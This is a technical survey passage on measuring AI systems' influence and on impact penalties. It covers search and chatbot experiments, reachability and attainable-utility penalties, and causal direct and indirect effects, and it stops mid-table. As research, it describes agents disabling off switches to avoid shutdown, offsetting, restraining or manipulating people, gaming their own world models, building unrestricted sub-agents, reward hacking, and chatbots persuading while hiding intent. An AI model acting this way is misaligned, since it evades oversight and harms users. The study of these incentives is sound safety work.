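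In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping-comparison services and displaying its own in prominent boxes. This decision motivated the experiment. To imitate the combination of demotion and prominent display, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues looked at searches where a shopping box appeared. Moving the top result down one place and adding ads and boxes reduced that result's clicks by 66% compared with a page that had neither ads nor boxes. These searches made up only 3.2% of the data.

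They then roughly estimated how much of a rival site's traffic Google could redirect. If 80% of visits come through Google, 70% of those come when the site ranks first or second, and the average loss of clicks is four-fifths of 66%, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). The 80% and 70% figures are assumptions, so a real investigation would have to replace them with traffic data.

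The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted directly, so they may not represent search users in general. But the Commission's figure for a two-place demotion in the UK was similar, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to this sample. The researchers tested only mild changes because they didn't want poor results to alter how people searched. An earlier experiment on Bing, cited in the Commission's case, had to stop after a week for that reason. Larger demotions would probably have larger effects.

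### When people influence or compete with one another

The theorem assumes no interference because the experiments rearrange one user's page at a time, while the operator could rearrange everyone's at once. The bound fails in the job market, where users compete. The first applicant to get the tool gains 25 points, and the gap would be 20 points in a trial that gave it to half the pool. The operator's power, starting from a market without the tool, is 0.10, or 10 points. Both estimates were supposed to be lower bounds on that power, but they are at least twice as large.

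Scarcity can also make a small experiment overstate a ranking's power. Suppose a hotel has 12 rooms, 100 people search each night, and moving the hotel to the top of the page raises a searcher's chance of booking it from 10% to 20%. An experiment on a few searchers would suggest a power of at least 0.10 over bookings. But if everyone saw the new order, bookings would rise only from 10 to 12 before the hotel filled up, a change of 0.02 per searcher. The bound could still hold for clicks, because any number of people can click on a full hotel.

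*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) discusses a routing app that a company tests on selected users before releasing it to everyone. A few drivers can follow the app's advice without affecting traffic, but thousands doing so can jam the recommended road.

Influence between people can have the opposite effect. If users share the links they click and the social multiplier is 2, a swap that changes clicks by 0.19 when made for one user at a time would change them by 0.38 when made for everyone. The bound would still hold, but it would miss half of the effect. According to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026), Facebook reported both kinds of interference in its ranking experiments, through social connections and through competition.

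If the action is applied to whole, separate markets, the change in the average outcome is a lower bound on power, because the average distance is never smaller than that change. This bound holds even if people within a market affect one another. In the job market it is zero, which is valid but useless. A saturation experiment would give a better bound by comparing users and non-users in half-covered markets with applicants in markets without the tool. It would show a 10-point gain for users and a 10-point loss for non-users, and therefore a power of at least 0.10.

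For web search, *Performative Prediction* argues that interference between users is unlikely over a short period because they don't see each other's clicks. A person's own earlier searches are a bigger concern. Each participant saw a mixture of arrangements, so they had little reason to stop trusting the top result. If Google permanently put a less relevant result first, people might learn to skip it, and the effect would shrink. The same problem arises when randomising cases for a judge who adapts to risk scores.

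### Chatbots and AI search

Two experiments from 2026 provide similar bounds for AI products, although neither uses the term "performative power". In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book through a search page or a chatbot. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored".

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
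|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% |

For an operator that already puts sponsored books first in its chatbot, telling the model to persuade would change the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 points, so the operator's performative power is at least 0.34. Random choice would have given 20%, and putting sponsored books first in the chatbot added about 7 points at most, so an analyst who considered only the order of the books would have missed nearly all of the operator's power. The harm is less clear, because persuasion didn't detectably change how many people kept their book when offered $1 instead. After the researchers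 revealed the promotion, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion groups.

E-books don't run out and participants chose separately, so one participant's treatment is unlikely to have affected another's choice during the experiment. But over months, people might warn each other about a chatbot that pushes products. Operators also have a growing commercial reason to build chatbots that do this. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) describes advertising in Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus.

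An auditor may not always need a new experiment, because chatbots often answer the same request in different ways by chance. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) uses this variation to estimate the effect of steering outputs towards some feature. The estimate includes the effects of whatever else tends to accompany that feature in the system's output, which is appropriate if the operator would steer the same system. Using the estimate to bound performative power would still require an assumption about interference.

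Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to hide Google's AI-written summaries from some of 1,065 American participants for two weeks. On searches that would trigger a summary, people made an average of 0.61 clicks on ordinary results when the summary was hidden and 0.38 when it was shown. Google's power over these clicks is therefore at least 0.23 per search. Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches, so the lower bound averaged over all searches is about 0.10.

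The extension sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. Participants who stayed in the study clicked through to publishers much less than the comparison group, but many left and others tried to get around the extension. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because those who stayed may differ from those who left. An operator's power also depends on how many people would put up with the change.

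The two-week comparison can't measure how publishers respond to losing visitors. If they published less, search results could get worse for everyone, including for people who never saw a summary.

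## What an impact penalty compares the world with

Performative power describes how far an operator could move people. An impact penalty uses a similar distance to restrain a single artificial agent. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ × d(sₜ₊₁, s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, d is the distance between the two, and λ is the weight on that distance. The agent can still make changes its task requires. If the penalty for breaking something is 10 points, the agent will walk around a vase when the detour loses it 2 points, but it will break eggs to make an omelette that earns 50.

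The penalty is a causal contrast with one treated unit, the agent, and no control group, so the comparison world has to come from a model.

Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of a very simple world, but good models are harder to get elsewhere. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to write formal models of nine simple games. Of the 134 game models that passed a mechanical check, only 28 exactly matched the reference version. Some mismatches, such as splitting one state into two, may be harmless, but a missing action or consequence would distort a penalty. Naiff and Goel (2023) also note in *Low-impact agency* that an agent has an incentive to alter its own model so that its actions appear to have little impact.

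### Three comparison worlds

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, which makes the penalty a before-and-after comparison. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent is penalized for the change even though it didn't cause it. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. The agent therefore has an *interference incentive*, a motive to stop changes it did not cause. "Interference" is used here in its everyday sense rather than its statistical one.

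The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be had the agent never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for removing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for each step the vase stays intact. If the penalty is 1 point a step for 18 steps, the agent ends with 32 points by keeping the vase safe. It ends with 47 if it puts the vase back on the belt, so that it breaks after 3 steps. This is called *offsetting*, where the agent undoes the consequences of its own task to return the world to the baseline.

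The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action. Removing the vase brings a one-time penalty of 1 point, and from then on the intact vase is part of the baseline. Putting it back would bring another 1-point penalty, so the agent leaves it alone.

In its basic form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, the baseline already includes the fall. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, in which the model predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing further after dropping the vase, and what would happen if it had never dropped it. The vase breaks only in the first case, so the agent is penalized when it drops the vase.

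Rollouts don't give the agent a reason to prevent harm that it has set in motion. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent driving a car toward a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so running the light adds no further penalty, while braking might.

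The stepwise penalties can therefore add up to something quite different from the agent's total effect. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind would then knock over a vase. The agent incurs a penalty for the vase when it opens the door. If the penalty covers all change, the agent incurs another when it closes the door and saves the vase, although the two actions together change nothing.

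Vika's solution is to return to the inaction baseline and reward the agent for every step on which its task remains done. The agent would then score higher by keeping the rescued vase intact than by breaking it, and closing the door would still reduce its penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also outweigh penalties for real harm. The agent would also have a reason to avoid shutdown, since it would keep receiving the reward while it ran. They suggest using a causal graph to identify which effects follow from the goal, and preventing the agent from undoing those effects but no others. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a distinct goal state.

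### Lost states and other goals

The designer also has to choose how to measure distance. One option is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state, but that measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss of access over all possible states:

d = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

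R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already at s and 0 if it can never get there. The discounted version is lower for states that take longer to reach.

Suppose a room contains three vases that an agent can break but not repair. There are eight combinations of intact and broken vases, all reachable at first. Ignoring travel time, breaking one vase leaves four reachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three leaves one, for a penalty of 0.875. With the stepwise baseline, breaking the second vase adds a penalty of only 0.25, and breaking the third adds 0.125, so an agent that has already done damage has less reason to avoid doing more.

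*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect from auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Dividing the sum by the total value available after doing nothing means the units don't matter. Even randomly generated goals can work. In one test, five were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner, because an action that limits one goal often limits many.

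Relative reachability penalizes only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation penalizes gains as well. Turner and colleagues justify penalizing gains with the example of an agent that will be shut down if it does nothing. Disabling its off switch leaves the agent better able to pursue nearly any goal, so a penalty on losses is zero, while a penalty on all change can be large.

Even then, the penalty needs rollouts to work. With the discounting in their experiments, staying on permanently scores 250 points under an auxiliary goal of staying on. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the off switch at the next step and score 249, so a one-step comparison penalizes disabling it now by only 1 point.

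Counting all change also discourages improvements. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that could capture carbon dioxide at no cost alongside its main task. The size of a change doesn't show whether it is harmful either. If an agent running a chemical plant is penalised according to the mass of its waste, it may choose to produce a small amount of toxic waste rather than a larger amount of harmless gas. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects, which requires estimates of how good each outcome is.

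Both measures also depend on the agent's own options, so they can miss much of its causal footprint. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner notes that attainable utility preservation would miss vases broken on the other side of the planet, because the breakage doesn't affect what the agent can achieve. According to Naiff and Goel, an agent can get around a limit on its own power by building a second agent without that limit. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead bases its objective on people's power to achieve their possible goals.

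### What the gridworld agents did

Krakovna and colleagues compared these choices in gridworlds, simple simulations where an agent moves between squares. Each agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts. In the box task, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it stays stuck. The table shows how agents behaved when penalized for losses of discounted relative reachability.

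| Task | Starting state | Never acted | Skipped last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Took it off the belt | Left it | Left it |
| Vase | Kept it safe | Put it back to break | Kept it safe |
| Box | Took the safe path | Took the safe path | Took the safe path |
| Off switch | Left it alone | Disabled it | No result |

When the penalty used the simpler measure, based on the agent's ability to get back to the baseline, agents pushed the box into the corner under every baseline. With the inaction baseline, penalizing all changes instead of only losses kept agents from disabling the off switch.

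Agents without a penalty usually left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe, so the penalty caused the failures in those two tasks. Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five tasks, and only the agent with the stepwise baseline, rollouts and a penalty on all change succeeded at all five. The two studies' results differ on one point, since Turner's agent with the starting-state baseline disabled the off switch.

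These results show which incentives each design creates, but they make the penalties look easier to use than they are. For each task, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted, and a designer who had such a measure in practice would have little need for an impact penalty.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues object that doing nothing isn't always safe. An agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it stops acting. Comparing with a world where the agent did nothing from the start of the task may not help, because the agent may have taken over a moving car from a human driver.

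When doing nothing would be dangerous, an impact penalty that compares the world with that default can also miss smaller harms. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Vika had already given a partial answer in reply to a reader. A baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen, and is meant to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. This is a good defence of using a baseline to assign responsibility, but a penalty also gives the agent an incentive to match the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a crash, staying on the road earns 5 points, crashing earns none, and the distance between the two outcomes is 10. If the penalty weight λ is above 0.5, the agent does better by crashing.

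A safer default, such as following the road, would solve this problem for a car, but someone would have to define one for every kind of task.

Better predictions can create another problem, because almost any action in a chaotic world eventually changes details such as the weather. An agent that predicts these changes accurately receives a large penalty for everything it does. Lindner and colleagues favour an idea from earlier work, comparing the probabilities of outcomes under each course of action instead of two exact futures, but they knew of no penalty that did this.

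The penalty's weight, λ, is also hard to set. A cautious designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing harm.

### Penalties for language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures are limited to simple settings such as gridworlds, because advanced agents can't fully observe their environments. However, Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that attainable utility preservation scales to complex environments. Learned models may make some of the calculations easier. For example, *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) uses distances within a learned model to estimate how hard a change is to reverse.

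In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the attainable-utility formula to language models by replacing each Qᵢ with an overseer's rating. They tested it on text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or hurt others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the same actions on qualities such as honesty and fairness. The penalty was the total difference between an action's ratings and those of a baseline action.

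Their method also adjusts the weight during play:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the harm from the last action, α is the target rate of harm and η is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.1, one violation raises λ by 0.09 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.01. The table gives averages over ten runs of one game, counting only violations the agent could have avoided.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
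|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, the agent committed far fewer violations with no clear loss of reward. But the games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was whichever action had the fewest violations. This avoids a dangerous default by assuming that someone can already identify the safest action. With violation counts for every action, a designer could penalise violations directly. The penalty also compares ratings of two actions rather than predictions of two worlds, so it can miss any effect that the overseers don't foresee. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to preventing rare catastrophes.

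A fixed rule needs no comparison world, but it can block useful behaviour. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) considers a rule that lets each language-model agent directly change only what its own task requires. The rule prevents agents from doing each other harmful favours without review, but it also prohibits harmless help.

Other researchers have reused the gridworlds without an impact penalty. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the box task. All four scored about 6 to 10 points lower on the hidden safety measure than on the reward they could see, though nobody had told them the goal. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), agents that received a simple danger warning worked out the safe detour, while agents that saw only the reward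 adopted the rule "Never move away from the goal's direction." The warnings require no model of the comparison world, but someone has to recognise the danger first.

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied language-model agents' risky actions during evaluation rather than training. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs overall and 38.8% of runs on tasks with ambiguous instructions. This test compares the agent's actions with what the user authorised, so it doesn't require predicting what would have happened without the agent, but it can't detect harm from authorised actions.

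## Whether people's reactions count as the agent's impact

Even if an agent takes only actions its user authorised, it can cause harm through how people respond. A designer who adds an impact penalty has to decide whether to penalise the agent for those responses. In 2018 Turner, who later developed attainable utility preservation, argued that either choice gives the agent a bad incentive.

### Restraining people or acting through them

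The argument has five steps:

1. The agent loses reward for every change it is charged with.
2. People also change the world, partly in reaction to the agent.
3. The agent can predict these reactions and influence them.
4. If the penalty counts the reactions, the agent can keep more reward by preventing them, so it has a reason to restrain people.
5. If the penalty leaves them out, the agent can get a change made for free by having a person make it, so it has a reason to act through people.

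Suppose an agent has to clear a shelf that holds a vase, and a broken vase carries a 20-point penalty. Carrying the vase to a table earns 6 points, but a visitor will then choose to break it. Locking the visitor out first takes time, which lowers the reward to 5. The agent could also talk the visitor into smashing the vase on the shelf, which clears the shelf quickly and earns 10.

| Plan | Score if the penalty counts the visitor's actions | Score if it leaves them out |
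|---|---|---|
| Carry the vase to the table, where the visitor breaks it | −14 | 6 |
| Lock the visitor out, then carry the vase | 5 | 5 |
| Talk the visitor into breaking it on the shelf | −10 | 10 |

The agent does best by locking the visitor out under the first rule and by talking them into it under the second, so neither rule favours leaving the visitor alone.

One critic doubted the fourth step, arguing that restraining people is itself a large effect, so an agent penalized for everything might simply avoid undue influence. The penalty in the example counts only broken vases. If it also subtracted more than 5 points for locking someone out, the agent would score highest by doing nothing. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count such restraint as an effect without also giving the agent a strong incentive to offset.

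The critic's point is weaker against quiet forms of restraint than against crude ones like locking people up, which changes many things. Keeping a secret may change very little. Another reader imagined an agent that finds a cure for cancer but tells nobody, because the patients' recoveries would count as its side effects.

The same reader suggested a measure that rates manipulation as a very large impact, but Turner found manipulation hard to define. An agent might force someone at gunpoint to break a vase, or it might do something ordinary and the person might then decide to break one. He saw no way to separate these cases without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, and he had become more pessimistic about finding a concise rule that avoids that judgment.

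### Total, direct and indirect effects

Statisticians have terms for effects that pass through an intermediate variable, here the human response. Let a be the agent's action and 0 inaction. H(a) is how people respond to a, and Y(a, h) is the outcome if the agent does a and people respond with h. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper he first presented in 2001, distinguishes four effects:

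Total effect: E[Y(a, H(a)) − Y(0, H(0))]

Controlled direct effect: E[Y(a, h) − Y(0, h)]

Natural direct effect: E[Y(a, H(0)) − Y(0, H(0))]

Natural indirect effect: E[Y(0, H(a)) − Y(0, H(0))]

The controlled direct effect fixes everyone's response at a value h that the analyst picks. The natural direct effect uses the response each person would have had if the agent had done nothing. For the natural indirect effect, the agent does nothing, but people respond as if it had acted. In studies of interference, "direct" instead means the effect of a person's own treatment, as opposed to other people's.

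Pearl gives the example of a firm wondering whether to hide a decision from a competitor. The firm needs to know the decision's natural direct effect, which leaves out the competitor's reaction.

Now suppose an agent moves a vase within a person's reach, and the person then chooses to break it. Y is 1 if the vase breaks. That happens only if the agent moves the vase and the person strikes at its new position, and the person strikes only if the agent has moved it. The total effect is

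Y(a, H(a)) − Y(0, H(0)) = 1 − 0 = 1

and the natural direct effect is

Y(a, H(0)) − Y(0, H(0)) = 0 − 0 = 0

A penalty on the total effect charges the agent for the person's decision, and a penalty on the natural direct effect doesn't.

Turner first considered the ordinary comparison with inaction, which gives the total effect. His second proposal tried to allow for people changing their minds in response to the agent. It kept the person's reaction in the comparison world and removed only the agent's act:

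Y(a, H(a)) − Y(0, H(a)) = 1 − 0 = 1

The person strikes at the same spot in both worlds, but the second world has no vase there to break. The agent is still penalized for the person's choice, which is why Turner rejected this proposal. The table compares it with the other effects in four cases.

| What happens | Total effect | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect | Turner's second proposal |
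|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks the vase | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent moves the vase within reach and a person breaks it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent persuades a person to break a vase already within reach | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent knocks the vase over and a person catches it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second proposal counts giving someone an opportunity as the agent's impact, but not persuading them. The natural direct effect counts neither, and it does count a breakage that someone prevented. In the second row, the vase breaks only when the agent's act and the person's response are combined, so the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero. A penalty on their sum would miss that breakage.

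At each turn, Turner's third version compares what follows if the agent takes its next action with what follows if it stops there, and penalizes only differences that also appear in the final outcome. An agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it therefore receives no penalty. According to Turner, this rule penalizes the agent for its own effects and not for other people's, which removes its incentive to restrain people but not its incentive to act through them.

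### When people react to an idle agent

H(0), what people do when the agent does nothing, is also a reaction. If a new agent does nothing, its owners will probably notice, conclude that the design has failed and build another.

Suppose an agent's work produces 10 tonnes of waste, but if the agent did nothing, its replacement would produce 9. The agent's total effect compared with inaction is then only 1 tonne. If the agent found a way to produce no waste, a penalty on all change would apply to the 9-tonne reduction from what its replacement would have produced.

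The natural direct effect combines the agent's action with people's response to inaction, so it evaluates a working agent in a world where its owners are replacing it, as they would if it did nothing. If the replacement is a similar agent that also predicts what would happen if it did nothing, it is unclear where the chain of predictions ends.

A designer could compare the outcome with a world in which the agent never existed. Lindner and colleagues point out that this differs from inaction because the agent's mere presence can influence its environment. But someone would still have to say whether its owners would have bought a different system. The designer could instead stipulate that people ignore the idle agent and carry on as usual. That gives a definite answer, but it compares the outcome with a world the designer has chosen rather than the one inaction would produce.

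*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) adds the practical test that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if it is clear how to carry out the intervention. A firm can sometimes hide a decision from a competitor, but it is much harder to have an agent work openly in an office while everyone there behaves as though it were idle.

### What experiments can't reveal

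The total effect is the easiest of the four to estimate. Researchers can run the agent in some randomly chosen places, leave it idle in others and compare the outcomes. To estimate a controlled direct effect, they also have to set people's responses. Neither experiment is enough to estimate natural effects, because these combine a person's response to one action with the consequences of another. Pearl explains that measuring them directly would mean testing the same people under both conditions, which is rarely feasible.

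Suppose an agent moves vases onto low shelves in many homes. Half of the homes have a clumsy resident, who breaks any vase on a shelf they touch. Every resident touches the shelf when there is a vase on it, and half of them touch it even when there isn't. Moving the vases leads to a breakage in half of the homes, so the total effect is 0.5.

The natural direct effect depends on which residents would have touched an empty shelf. It is 0.5 if those residents are the clumsy ones and 0 if they are the careful ones. Experiments that randomise where the vases are, who touches the shelves, or both would give the same results in either case. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to measure clumsiness or test the same residents twice.

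An agent can always calculate a penalty from a model, because the model can combine any action with any response from people. But two models that fit all the same experimental results could give penalties of 0 and 0.5, and the designer couldn't use those results to tell which was right.

### Removing the reward for influence

A designer can also change what the agent gains from people's reactions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, have the designer label part of the world as *delicate*, which means that it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to harm through deliberate action. A user's political beliefs are one example. The agent then chooses the action a that maximises

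U(a, Z(0))

where U is its total reward and Z(0) is how the delicate part would develop under a default action, such as doing nothing. This is a *path-specific objective*. It counts the action's effects on reward except those that pass through the delicate part.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the path-specific objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as though the person will stay on the short path, so it gains nothing from pushing them and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

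Removing the agent's incentive to influence the delicate part protects it only if that part is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Users' preferences weren't stable in a simulation of a content recommender, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

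The designer decides which influence is off limits by choosing what to label as delicate, a choice that Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. The designer also picks the default action.

Experiments can't identify the objective once effects last more than one time step. A video that a user watches today can affect both their tastes and what they click on tomorrow. The calculation requires today's viewing to take its default value when it affects tastes and its actual value when it affects clicks, but no user can have both histories. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) gives the general condition, under which an effect usually can't be identified if a variable feeds both a counted path and an excluded one.

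Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest approximations. The designer can simulate a trusted default policy, predict how tastes normally develop, or freeze them at their current values. All three remove the agent's incentive to change tastes, even when the estimates are inaccurate.

### Penalising changes in preferences

Designers can also keep rewarding a recommender for engagement while penalising it for changing what users like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, score each item a user chooses in three ways: by the user's current preferences, by their starting preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The recommender maximises the sum of these scores, so it scores poorly when users choose items they value only because it changed their preferences.

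They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers could see.

| Recommender trained for long-term reward | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| With penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

The penalty reduced engagement, the score by current preferences, by about 30%. The other two scores were bound to improve somewhat because the training rewarded them. In a harder test, the researchers trained the recommender using a model of the users learned from their past choices. The recommender still scored 5.6 and 4.4 on those two measures when the researchers checked it against the true preferences.

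Here the designer decides which changes in preferences are safe, and the penalty also discourages harmless changes that the designer didn't list. The random recommender stands in for having no recommender. Estimating the penalty from real data requires assuming a model of how preferences lead to choices, because a platform records clicks but not preferences. The platform could check the model's predictions of clicks, but not its estimates of preferences.

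A later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), casts doubt on whether any general rule can identify the acceptable changes. It defines influence as any departure from how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is positive from the third theory on, although the original Bob never wanted to see any.

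"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives, including rating everything by the person's initial, final or natural preferences. Each either allows undesirable influence in some examples or is too cautious to be practical. The strictest accepts a policy only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction, and in many settings only inaction meets that standard.

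They also argue that a case's mathematical structure may not reveal which influence is legitimate. The numbers in Bob's example could equally describe someone who hates exercise at first and comes to love it. Many people would welcome that influence, so even perfect data on how preferences change wouldn't settle whether an influence is legitimate.

### What causal diagrams show about incentives

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) distinguishes influence that benefits an agent from influence that is only a side effect of its work. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if influencing that variable helps it earn reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) relates this incentive to a non-zero natural indirect effect on reward through the variable. An agent has an *impact incentive* if every optimal policy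 can move the variable more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would leave it, whether or not doing so earns reward.

A diagram with an arrow for each causal link can rule out control incentives and impact incentives. For a single decision, a control incentive over a variable is possible only if some chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the reward. An impact incentive requires only that the decision affects both the variable and the reward.

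Suppose a recommender earns reward for clicks. Its posts influence users' opinions, which influence what they click on, so it may have a control incentive over opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a model predicts from users' original opinions. Changing opinions then no longer affects its reward, but the posts can still change opinions as a side effect, so an impact incentive can remain.

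Penalizing an agent for its impact on opinions creates a new causal path, from its posts through opinions to the penalty. As Carey points out, the agent then has a control incentive over opinions, because it gets more reward by keeping them close to the baseline. This is the fourth step of Turner's argument in a different form. Any penalty that depends on people's reactions can give the agent a reason to control those reactions.

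Carey thinks this control is sometimes desirable. If politically motivated creators are drawing users towards extremism, a designer may want the recommender to counter them by suppressing their content, and an impact penalty would encourage that. If the worry is that the recommender itself will manipulate people, he prefers a path-specific objective, which leaves users free to discover new interests.

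The designer again makes the value judgments, by choosing the variable, the baseline and the distance. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists or how strong it is. The answer can also depend on what the designer treats as the agent, even when the physical system is the same. In Carey's example, a learning system has a control incentive over its future surroundings if the whole system is the agent, but not if the agent is the component that picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

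Measuring how far each person's opinions have moved requires knowing what that person would have thought under the baseline. Carey suggests instead comparing the distribution of opinions across the population, which an experiment can estimate. But this comparison can miss large changes. If an electorate is evenly split between two parties and a recommender switches every voter to the other party, the distribution stays the same.

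### Which effect to penalise

Designers can check the total effect by experiment, and an agent penalized for it can't avoid the penalty by acting through people. But the penalty also gives the agent a reason to restrain people or keep things from them. That may be acceptable for a few specific outcomes that the designer does want the agent to control, such as the spread of extremist content.

For most other purposes, the natural direct effect is a better choice, as long as the reward leaves out the same reactions as the penalty. The agent then maximises

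R(a, H(0)) − λ |Y(a, H(0)) − Y(0, H(0))|

where R is the task reward and λ is the penalty's weight. Nothing in this expression depends on how people actually respond to the action, so the agent gains nothing by provoking a response or preventing one. In the shelf example, talking the visitor into breaking the vase now scores 0, because the calculation assumes that the visitor does nothing and the shelf stays full. Locking the visitor out scores 5, and carrying the vase to the table scores 6. The agent therefore carries the vase and leaves the visitor alone.

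The visitor still breaks the vase, however. Such an agent has no reason to avoid accidentally provoking harmful reactions, so the rule is safe only where people's behaviour is stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. The designer must also trust a model's prediction of a combination that nobody can observe, and decide what people would do if the agent were idle.

The rule can also make an agent useless if its purpose is to influence people. A tutoring system that isn't rewarded for its pupils' learning has no incentive to teach them. Its designer would have to count what the pupils learn but exclude other effects, such as their attachment to the tutor. These effects are hard to separate if pupils learn more because they are attached to it.

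## Choosing the estimand for a deployment audit

An auditor of that tutoring system would count the pupils' attachment to it, even if the designer left attachment out of the reward. An audit covers whatever the system has done to people, but its readers may use it to make different decisions. The table matches five common questions to estimands. Its last column gives the answers for the market of 100 applicants and 50 jobs when half the applicants use the AI writing tool.

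| Question | Estimand | What it compares | Answer in the job market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the system exist at all? | Global treatment effect | Everyone has it, or no one does | 0 |
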